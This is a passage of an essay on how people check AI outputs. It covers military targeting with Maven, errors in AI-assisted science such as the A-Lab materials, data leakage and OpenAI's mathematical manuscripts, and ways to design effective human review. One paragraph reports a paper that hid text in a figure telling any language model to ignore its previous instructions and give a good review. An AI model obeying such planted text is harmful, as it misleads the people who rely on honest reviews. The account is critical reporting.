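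Maven might have contributed to the increase in strikes, since one of its purposes was to find more targets. But President Trump had loosened the rules shortly before it arrived. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 he designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, even without Maven. The period before Maven also includes about nine months under the looser rules, which makes it a poor baseline.

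*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that special operations troops in Somalia at first found Maven useless and disconnected it. They later found that it could sometimes help them detect people and vehicles, and on one raid it detected someone hiding in bushes whom the people watching the video had missed, but more than half of its detections were wrong. Some of the 153 strikes therefore probably took place without Maven, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

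The death counts are uncertain too. Airwars' earlier summary, *US Forces in Somalia*, estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, while the US military has confirmed only five. The new analysis gives a minimum of 104 for just four of those years, more than the earlier minimum for the whole campaign, so it must count some incidents differently. The comparison still has some value if Airwars used the same method before and after December 2017.

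During the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State group, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a survivor, told NPR that he and two friends had been on their way home from work at an olive press. His friends died, and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

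If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander still had to decide who was in it. A more accurate vehicle detector would not have helped with that. He was in the middle of a raid, and the public does not know what else he had been told or how long he took to decide.

Supporters of Maven can point to mistakes that people made without it, such as the US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 that killed ten civilians after the military misidentified its target. A member of the Maven team later claimed that the civilians would have lived if the military had received AI for its drone cameras sooner. That is possible, but the software would have had to distinguish harmless activity from preparations for an attack, which is much harder than finding a car. To test such claims, researchers would need to know, for each strike, whether software had suggested the target,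 what the people who approved the strike looked at, and who was at the site. The Pentagon holds most of the first two kinds of information, but it often does not know who was there.

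## Scientific results accepted without enough checking

Scientists who doubt a published result can often examine the data behind it, which outsiders cannot do with most air strikes. But in several recent cases they did so only after publication, and found that software had produced something wrong, already known or very hard to follow. One case was a claim that a robotic laboratory had made 41 new materials. In another, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts and withdrew three within a day.

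### The A-Lab's new materials

The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, is a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic powders. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) originally reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* that the lab had made 41 novel compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days. Software trained on published recipes proposed ingredients and temperatures, robots mixed and heated the powders, and other software analysed what each attempt had produced. If the target made up less than half of the product, the system tried another recipe.

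The laboratory shone X-rays on each powder to identify it. Crystals scatter X-rays strongly at particular angles that depend on how their atoms are arranged, so chemists can identify a crystal from the peaks in a plot of intensity against angle. The system had no measured patterns for its targets, so software calculated the pattern expected from each predicted crystal. Two machine-learning models used these patterns to estimate what the powder contained. Another program then checked the answer by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a proposed crystal structure, for example by changing the distances between atoms, until its calculated pattern is as close as possible to the measured one.

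A close fit shows that the proposed structure could explain the measurements, but a known material may explain them just as well. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through the patterns as specialists in solid-state chemistry. They counted 36 compounds as full successes by the A-Lab's own standard, including two that needed human help, and found at least one of four problems in 35 of them:

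| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measurements very badly | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit is not the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the product is the predicted ordered crystal and not a known disordered one | 24 |
| The compound was already in the standard database | 3 |

The most common problem concerns how different metals are arranged in a crystal. In a crystal of magnesium and nickel, for example, each metal may have its own fixed positions, or the two may occupy the same positions at random. The database of predicted materials included only ordered crystals, because random arrangements are hard to calculate. It predicted an ordered form of Mg₃NiO₄, which should produce an extra diffraction peak at about 21 degrees, but the measured pattern had no such peak. The spacing of the atoms matched that expected for a random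 mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for many years. Five other compounds were probably disordered materials from the 1980s, closely related to a yellow pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought automated refinement was not yet reliable, and they criticised looking only for evidence of the target compound. A chemist who mixes three elements to make a new compound should first check whether leftover ingredients or known compounds of those elements could explain the diffraction pattern.

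Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, had replied to an early version of the criticism in December 2023. According to the magazine Chemistry World, he gave more data to support the compounds and accepted that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. That aim is reasonable for an experiment in automation, but a claim to have discovered 41 materials still needed the better refinement.

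In 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published a formal correction, *Author Correction*. They re-analysed the patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and classed the other four as inconclusive. They also explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

The correction and the criticism conflict less than they appear to, because they classify the same products differently. The corrected paper counts an attempt as successful even if the product is a partly disordered version of the target, whereas Leeman and colleagues would often call the same powder a known material. The A-Lab may therefore have made most of its target compounds, few or none of which were new. Its software was right about 90% of the time by the corrected paper's standard. However, the claim that attracted attention was that the materials were new to science,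 which the software was never designed to establish.

### Data leakage

The correction also removed a forty-first compound because it had mistakenly been in the training data, so making it was not a fair test of whether the system could handle an unfamiliar material. This is data leakage, in which information from the test set reaches a model during training and makes the model look better than it is.

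Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 drone photographs of 200 vehicles, five of each, and wants software that can tell missile launchers from lorries. It trains the software on 800 photographs chosen at random and tests it on the other 200. More than 99% of the test photographs will show a vehicle that also appears in the training set, so the software can identify a lorry by recognising the barn behind it from a training photograph. It might score 97% on the test but only 70% on vehicles that were not in the training set. If the laboratory had put all five photographs of each vehicle in either the training set or the test set, the test score would have been close to 70%.

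The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan collected reports of such errors for *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023) and found that they affected 294 papers in 17 fields. The count does not show how common leakage is, because it includes only fields in which somebody had looked for it and published the result.

Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined research on predicting civil wars. Complex machine-learning models had appeared to do much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage, the complex models were not substantively better. In one case, researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, which gave the model some information about the cases it would be tested on. Leakage can also come from a variable that gives away the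 answer, such as whether a patient takes blood-pressure medicine when the model is meant to predict whether the patient has high blood pressure.

A person who reads only the output cannot see any of this. In the vehicle example, someone could check all 200 test photographs and confirm that the software labelled 97% of them correctly. The mistake is in how the laboratory divided the photographs, so finding it requires the data and the code. Kapoor and Narayanan say that nobody could have caught the errors in the civil-war studies by reading the papers.

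Leakage can also make an old result look like a discovery. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) cites a paper by Juelsholt whose title reports that MatterGen, an AI system that proposes new materials, "predicts compounds from the training dataset". A chemist who made such a compound would confirm that it exists, but not that MatterGen can find new ones.

### Believing one understands more than one does

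In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argue that AI tools can make scientists believe they understand more than they do. A scientist whose model predicts well may think she knows why something happens when she only knows what the model predicts. Similarly, psychologists have found that people who have just searched the internet for explanations tend to overestimate what they could explain unaided.

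Messeri and Crockett also think that scientists may overestimate how much they have explored. A team can believe it is considering every promising hypothesis when it is considering only those its tools can test. For example, even a thorough search of the database of ordered crystals cannot find a disordered material. Scientists may also treat an AI tool as free of any point of view, although its training data reflect what people chose to measure and write down. The danger is greatest when a whole field adopts the same tools, because there may be nobody left who works differently enough to notice what the tools miss.

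One can reply that scientists have always depended on things they don't fully understand. Most biologists couldn't explain every part of an electron microscope, but they trust it because other people have tested it. The philosopher Eamon Duede argues along related lines in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023) that it need not matter that nobody can follow how a model reached its output, as long as scientists use the output to decide what to investigate and then establish the result in some other way. Crystallographers use AlphaFold's predictions in much this way.

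This is a good answer to the worry about explanations, as long as the other check takes place. At the A-Lab, the check was another automated step that started from the same predicted structures. The reply is weaker against the worry about exploration, because no experiment can test a hypothesis that nobody proposed.

Messeri and Crockett's argument also rests mostly on general research into how people think, not on measurements of scientists using AI. Some later evidence fits the idea that research is narrowing. Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41 million papers for *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026). Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but research using AI covered about a 5% narrower range of topics. AI may not have caused the narrowing, since it is easiest to use in fields that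 already have plenty of data. The narrower range also does not show that anyone was under an illusion about it.

### Papers written by AI agents

In 2025 AI systems began to produce whole papers. The company Sakana submitted three manuscripts written by its AI Scientist-v2 system for peer review at a machine-learning conference workshop. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

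*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that conference acceptance is weak evidence of the quality of research by AI agents. A developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes, and reviewers often disagree. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

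Kirgis and colleagues therefore chose graders who already knew the subject well. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model and further credit for computing. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect distribution shift in models that make predictions from tables of data. The researchers who had written the papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

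The agents did all the engineering, including fixing faults in rented computers. They also reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. In the study of distribution shift, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not help and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents had started with ideas like the original authors' but abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small or badly designed tests.

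AI reviewers also checked the agents' work and were somewhat useful. One never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that human experts later raised. But it listed the fatal problems among many small ones, and the agents added caveats when they needed to redesign the study. Another AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. Someone using only that tool might have thought the papers were ready to publish.

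Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results, but Kirgis and colleagues have yet to report on the newer models they plan to test. Their evidence is still more informative than an ordinary review in one respect. The graders had spent months on the same question, so they could tell whether an idea had failed or had only been tested poorly.

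### Invented references

Reviewers also miss errors that take no expertise to find. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported that it had checked the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025 and found at least 100 invented references across 51 of them, about 1% of the total. Language models can generate a reference to a paper that does not exist, with a plausible title and real researchers listed as authors. The conference's organisers replied that a false reference does not necessarily invalidate the rest of a paper.

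Citations of non-existent works have quickly become more common in medicine. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that Maxim Topaz and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. About one paper in 2,828 cited a non-existent work in 2023, one in 458 did in 2025, and one in 277 did in the first seven weeks of 2026. They used AI to distinguish invented works from real ones with badly formatted titles, so their counts may contain some mistakes. Experienced academics make such errors too. In November 2026 a publisher retracted an editorial about academic freedom by three editors of an education journal. At least nine of its 31 references either did not exist or named the wrong journal or authors.

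An invented reference is a reason to examine the rest of a paper more closely, because it shows that nobody opened the source before citing it. The organisers of NeurIPS are right, though, that it does not show that an experiment failed. A search can expose a non-existent paper in about a minute. Finding out that a real paper does not support the claim attached to it takes much longer, and none of these counts includes that kind of error.

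Some authors have tried to exploit reviewers who leave the reading to AI. Retraction Watch describes a paper with text hidden in one of its figures, in tiny letters the same colour as the graph. The text was an instruction to any language model to ignore its previous instructions and give the paper a good review. A person would probably not notice it, and it could only work if a reviewer gave the paper to a chatbot.

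### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

People have misread what AI systems produced even in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof step by step. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found the solutions in existing papers. The website listed the problems as "open" only because the mathematician who ran it did not know of a solution. The literature search was useful, but the researchers described it incorrectly.

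By August 2026 OpenAI's models were producing their own proofs. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. OpenAI's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and took responsibility for their correctness.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results. It described them as raw research data and warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors. OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and the company published the results it considered significant. The manuscripts include claims about some of the best-known problems in mathematics and computer science. An independent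 group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but did not endorse the results.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to OpenAI's repository. The rest relied on written arguments that someone would have to read. At a week per manuscript, one expert would need about 14 years to read all 722.

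OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on a construction from it. The company also revised 14 others, some to repair their proofs. Accounts differ on who found the wrong sign. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI discovered the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

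Mathematicians have read only part of the collection since then. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He considered only seven relevant and found only one with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some serious errors among those that no computer has checked. Three withdrawals out of 722 is not a good estimate of the error rate, since it includes only the errors found so far.

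Some of the manuscripts are hard to check because they are badly written. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have started by releasing the results that had Lean proofs. That would have let mathematicians begin with the papers whose results were least likely to be wrong.

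### What a proof checker settles

A small program at the centre of Lean, called the kernel, checks that every step of a formal proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. It checks late steps as strictly as early ones, and it would have rejected a proof that depended on a wrong sign. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out that someone must still check that the author has not added a convenient axiom or used "sorry", a Lean command that marks a step as unproved. Software can search for both.

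Lean cannot check that the formal statement is what the mathematician meant. For example, Lean has a type of whole number that cannot be negative, and it will accept a proof that 3 − 5 = 0 for numbers of this type. The proof is correct under Lean's definition of subtraction, but a person who meant ordinary subtraction has proved the wrong thing. An author can also include conditions that nothing satisfies. Lean would accept a proof that every number both greater than 10 and less than 8 is prime, because there are no such numbers and so no counterexamples. In a long formalisation, a mistake like this may be in a definition hundreds of lines away from the theorem.

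A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof beside it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example, the theorem that this expression is never negative when x is at least −1:

$$x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x-1)^2(x+1)$$

A chatbot running GPT-6 Astra was given a wrong proof, which factorised an expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product equals −1, while the original expression equals 1. When asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot produced a correct proof with the right factors. Lean accepted it, which established that the theorem was true, but a user would have been wrong to take this as confirmation of the written argument.

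Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches of this kind in OpenAI's most famous result, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem announced in September 2026. The problem asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, and it carries a $1 million prize. One step in the written paper bounds the size of a function using four extra derivatives (measures of how quickly something changes) of another function. The corresponding step in Lean uses five, which gives a weaker result, and its argument is somewhat different. The Lean code therefore cannot confirm the step as the paper states it.

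The three mathematicians do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. They also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This rules out a program that translates every possible text faithfully, but experts can still compare an individual paper with its code.

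| Question | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement follow from the axioms? | Lean, if the proof has no gaps or added axioms |
| Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians meant? | A mathematician who reads the statement and its definitions |
| Is the written proof correct? | A mathematician, or Lean if the formal proof really matches it |
| Is the result new, and does it credit earlier work? | People who know the literature |

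Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results in the August release used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. All ten results had Lean proofs, but Lean checks whether an argument is valid, not where its ideas came from. Two mathematicians who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem also alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas, which the company denied.

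For one later claim, OpenAI is having people check the proof before it is published. On 26 October it said that its model had proved part of another million-dollar problem, on the mathematical foundations of Yang–Mills theory in physics. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it. Mathematicians have criticised this secrecy as well, because five people now have to do checking that the whole field could have shared.

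## Measures that keep the human check effective

The five physicists checking OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof have the whole argument, the expertise to follow it and the power to hold it back. Most people who review alerts or targets have less information, expertise or power. Organisations can help these reviewers, but several measures that stop people accepting wrong outputs also make them reject more correct ones.

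### Judging before seeing the output

An analyst who reads the software's label, "launcher, 92%", before she looks at the image already has an answer in mind and may look mainly for things that fit it. If she has to record her own answer before she sees the software's, she has to examine the image, and the organisation gets a record of what she thought without the software's influence.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the X-ray, and the other eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis. The first two rows below cover only findings on which experts usually agree, because the right answer is uncertain for the others.

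| Diagnoses that were correct | AI shown with the X-ray | AI shown after a first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| When the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| All findings | 91% | 90% |

Judging each X-ray first made the radiologists less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The differences are small, and chance could explain some of them. The AI alone scored 94% on all findings, so these radiologists would have done better by trusting it more. The extra step added almost no time, since both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray.

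People who have committed themselves to an answer may also be reluctant to change it. The radiologists who judged first revised only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those where the AI disagreed with them. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) found that psychologists trusted an AI's recommendation more when it matched their own judgement. This is a problem because a recommendation can correct a person's mistake only if it disagrees with them.

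In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts estimating the percentage of tumour cells also made their own judgement before seeing the AI's, but they gave way much more easily, perhaps because adjusting a percentage is easier than withdrawing a diagnosis. On average, they moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate, whether or not this brought them closer to the truth.

The same idea applies to two human readers in breast screening. In Europe, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, and a third decides if they disagree. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* compared second readers who could see the first reader's decision with those who could not, using data on 1.1 million women in England. Second readers were more likely to recall a woman for further tests if they could see that the first reader had recalled her. Hiding the decision reduced recalls and raised the share of recalled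 women who had cancer from 20.6% to 22.1%, with no clear change in the number of cancers found. When a second reader simply follows the first, the woman loses an independent second opinion and the third reader's review.

*Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that other studies found that hiding the decision increased recalls. The English result may differ because a third reader settled every disagreement in that trial. A third reader still cannot correct a mistake that the first two share, as *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* points out about eye screening in which an AI replaces one of the readers.

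An independent second reading takes a lot of extra work. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms, in which the first readers found 616 cancers. The second readers found another 82, or one for about every 1,200 extra readings. In all, they recalled 612 more women, 530 of whom did not have cancer.

Designers have to hide the output everywhere, including in the list of cases. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a programme in which radiologists could see whether the AI had tagged a case "normal" before they opened it. Some chose their viewing software based on that tag.

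### Making people stop before they accept

Another way to prevent hasty acceptance is to add a small obstacle, which psychologists call a cognitive forcing function. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), these began in medicine and aviation with devices such as checklists and a rule that a doctor must name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

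In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion behind an obstacle |
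|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The obstacles helped people resist wrong suggestions but did not improve their overall score, so they must have made people less accurate when the AI was right. Judging from the figures, people in those cases chose correctly about 72% of the time if they saw the AI's suggestion at once and about 67% if they met an obstacle. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues describe the same side effect in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022).

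If those differences held at other error rates, the obstacles would increase the total number of right answers only when the AI was wrong more than about 21% of the time. With an AI that was wrong 2% of the time, they would lower the share of right answers by about 4.5 percentage points. These estimates are rough, because the five-point loss is uncertain and people behave differently with a more reliable system. An armed force might still accept the loss to avoid mistaken strikes.

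Participants also disliked the obstacles, which worked best for people who already tended to think things through, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM. The people most likely to accept an output without thinking may therefore benefit least.

None of these obstacles required a written reason. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested a similar requirement with 150 people who chatted with an AI that tried to manipulate them, for example into booking a more expensive hotel with worse ratings. Without help, they made the choice the AI wanted 71.7% of the time. A warning at the right moment reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the rate was 63.0%, not clearly different from either of the others. The paper also cites an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues in which forcing methods failed to reduce a biased AI's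 effect on decisions about mental-health emergencies.

A requirement to give a reason can easily become a formality. An officer who approves 80 targets an hour could paste "consistent with imagery" into every file. It would probably help more to ask for something the officer can only find by looking at the imagery, such as the date of the newest image or the most likely innocent explanation for the object.

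*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that forcing methods don't go far enough, because the software still explains only its own answer and gives no help with the alternatives. It proposes that software show the evidence for and against each hypothesis the person is considering. An image analyst, for example, would see the evidence for and against a launcher, a lorry and a water tank, with no recommendation. This should reduce the pull towards one answer, but it takes longer to read and loses some of the benefit when the software is more accurate than the analyst.

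### Explanations and confidence scores

An explanation improves judgement when it makes the output easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes. People can solve an easy maze unaided, so an explanation adds little, but solving a hard one takes much longer than checking whether a highlighted route hits a wall. Explanations reduced overreliance when they reduced the effort of checking, which is a term in the earlier formula.

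de Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, used similar tasks, finding the shortest path through a network and correcting spelling and grammar. They gave some people only part of the explanation, hoping to make them work out the rest. This reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions, but by less than a full explanation did, according to *AI Watchdog*. When people can verify each step, hiding some of the steps seems to be a mistake.

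Many explanations cannot be checked like this. In the meal experiment, the AI's mistakes came from failing to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so the only sign of the error was a missing item. Participants could have found the missing item by comparing the list with the photograph, but only 8% of their answers were right. A military explanation such as "matches the shape of a launcher" has the same weakness if the software never considered a water tank.

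An explanation that people cannot check may simply make them more willing to agree. The Israeli personnel in the earlier study approved more of the strikes the software recommended when it gave more detailed explanations, which would be an improvement only if those strikes should have been approved.

Confidence scores can help a reviewer decide where to look first, but the way software displays them can influence the reviewer's decisions. In the study of X-rays, a red triangle appeared beside any finding to which the AI gave at least 60% confidence. Radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start reported 20% of the findings scored 55% to 59% and 48% of those scored 60% to 65%. The scores were nearly the same, so most of the jump probably came from the triangle. Among radiologists who judged the X-rays before seeing the AI's results, the rise was smaller, from 25% to 40%.

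A designer could replace the triangle with a track record, such as "of the last 200 alerts with this score in this region, 130 were correct". This record would reflect the current base rate, but the organisation would have to find out what happened after each alert.

### Planted test cases

An organisation can secretly mix cases with known answers into reviewers' work. This can keep reviewers alert to rare errors and show whether they would notice one. The Kepler team tested its software in a similar way with artificial planets.

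Many airports test baggage screeners by having the X-ray machine occasionally add the image of a gun or bomb to the picture of a real bag. The screener then gets a message showing whether they caught or missed the test image. Screeners therefore see threats far more often than real ones occur, and managers can measure how many each person misses. However, screeners may learn to recognise the artificial images, and those who score well may still miss a weapon unlike any in the machine's library.

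LIGO and Virgo tested their whole organisation with a fake gravitational-wave signal. According to LIGO's account, the scientists agreed that a few colleagues could secretly add any number of signals to the data, including none, and record what they had done in a sealed envelope. On 16 September 2010 the scientists on duty saw a strong signal that rose in frequency, as expected when two dense objects merge. They nicknamed it the Big Dog because it seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major.

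The collaborations treated the signal as real. They asked several telescopes to look for an accompanying flash, checked the instruments and wrote a paper announcing the discovery. On 14 March 2011, at a joint meeting, LIGO's leaders revealed that the signal was false, according to Laser Focus World's *False alarm raises integrity of LIGO report*.

The test covered both the software and the people, and the search methods gave different results. By one search's estimate, noise would produce such a convincing signal only once in 7,000 years, according to slides from ICRR (2011), a Japanese research institute. For a search for bursts of any shape, the figure was about once in three years, too often for the signal to count as a detection. According to the slides, the test itself was also flawed, because the people who made the signal had used old code that reversed the sign of one of the data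 streams.

Slides from LIGO (2017) describe how the possibility of a test signal affected the scientists. Those hoping for a Nobel Prize had to consider that a signal might be false, and those tempted to dismiss it and go to bed had to consider that it might be real. When LIGO detected its first gravitational wave in 2015, many members suspected another test until the leadership told them otherwise.

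The test took about six months of intense work, which a participant describes in Nautilus' *The Cosmologists Who Faked It* as swinging between exhilaration and exhaustion. Such tests therefore have to be rare. For that observing run, GWOSC's *S6 Compact Binary Coalescence Hardware Injections*, part of LIGO's public data archive, lists only six blind injections and trial injections. The organisers also have to record every test. A later search of LIGO's old data found what looked like two neutron stars merging in 2007, but it was a test signal missing from the public list.

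Managers can run smaller tests often. Suppose an analyst checks 100 outputs a day from software that is wrong 0.9% of the time, so she sees about one error a day. If her managers plant four more each day, nearly 5% of the outputs she sees will be wrong, and she will have 4% more work. She also has a personal reason to check, because any planted error she misses goes on her record. However, she may start rejecting more correct outputs, so her managers need to measure those mistakes too. In targeting, the software must also remove a planted case immediately after the review, so it can never reach a weapon.

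### Records that go out of date

In the Minab case, senior officers approved some old records despite the software's warnings, according to CNN's sources. A block, unlike a warning, stops the work until someone deals with the problem.

For the software to be able to block a target, each record needs a source, the date someone last verified it and an expiry date. If a record had expired, the software would refuse to add the site to a target list until an analyst attached newer evidence. Anything derived from the record should carry the date of the oldest information it depends on. For example, if the software recommends a target today because of an entry from 2013, the officer should see 2013 on the screen.

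The display should also show where the evidence originally came from, so that two reports quoting the same intercepted call appear as one source.

Keeping records current takes a lot of work. If a force has records of 10,000 fixed sites and an analyst needs an hour to verify each one, checking them all every year would occupy about six people full time. The force could reduce the work by setting a longer expiry period for a runway's record than for that of a building in a town, which is more likely to change use.

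People under pressure may bypass the block by entering a new date without looking at anything. The software can make this harder by requiring a new image and the name of the person who examined it. There is little public evidence of how well such blocks work in targeting.

### How many cases a person sees, and which ones

If software doubles its output and the number of reviewers stays the same, each case gets half the review time. This can happen without anyone deciding on it or reporting it. A limit on cases per reviewer makes the shortage visible, because the extra cases form a queue. The organisation then has to choose whether to add staff, accept a delay or leave some cases out.

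At five minutes a case, a reviewer can check at most 12 cases an hour. Reviewers may still use the five minutes badly, so this limit works better together with planted cases. It also delays correct outputs, which could be unacceptable for a missile warning.

Another option is to send people only the cases about which the software is uncertain. Suppose it produces 10,000 outputs, and reviewers examine the 1,000 with the lowest confidence and catch 90% of the errors among them:

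| | Outputs | Wrong | Caught by reviewers | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence, reviewed | 1,000 | 300 | 270 | 30 |
| High confidence, not reviewed | 9,000 | 180 | 0 | 180 |

This uses the reviewers' time efficiently. If they had chosen 1,000 outputs at random, they would have caught only about 43 errors. But 180 of the 210 remaining errors are among the outputs that nobody examined. If the enemy adopts a new decoy that the software confidently mistakes for a launcher, the number of these confident errors could rise from 180 to 900 without any change in the reviewers' queue.

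Checking a random sample of the confident outputs would reveal the change. A sample of 300 would be expected to contain about 6 errors before the decoy appeared and about 30 afterwards. It would catch few of the total errors, but it would show that the software's confidence was no longer justified. The reviewers should not know which cases come from the sample, or they may read them quickly. In the national mammography programme, the viewing software offered a separate list of cases tagged "normal" for faster reading, which is efficient but means the radiologist knows what to expect.

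### Training and practice without the tool

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend that organisations set standards for what users must understand about a system before they use it. Tesla's experience suggests that warnings are a poor substitute for that understanding. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars and updated their software with more prominent alerts and checks. The update included no training, and drivers could easily skip the written summary. US regulators opened a new investigation the following April.

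The same study cites evidence that drivers who first used a more capable automated system carried their trust over to others that could be less capable. An analyst who moves to a new detector may do the same, so it would be sensible to repeat training whenever the software changes. The training should include examples of the new version's typical mistakes.

Training should also include cases in which the software is right but looks wrong. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin conclude from their test of West Point cadets that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce algorithm aversion, and that the two may need different remedies. A course that covered only the software's failures might teach people to distrust it in general. Experienced staff need training too, judging by the radiologists in the mammogram experiment.

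People who may have to work without the tool also need to practise without it. The Polish doctors who found fewer growths in colonoscopies without AI may have lost some of their unaided skill. They could practise on recorded examinations, so that no patient would lose the benefit of the software. A seismologist could search an hour of old recordings without the automatic list and then compare the events she finds with the final bulletin. Practice takes time from current work, and it is unclear how much is enough. Scoring the practice regularly would at least show whether a person's unaided skill was declining.

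### How to test a human check

An organisation that claims to have a human check should be able to answer five questions about the person who performs it:

| Question | Evidence that would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Do they have enough time? | Minutes spent on each case, compared with how long a proper check takes |
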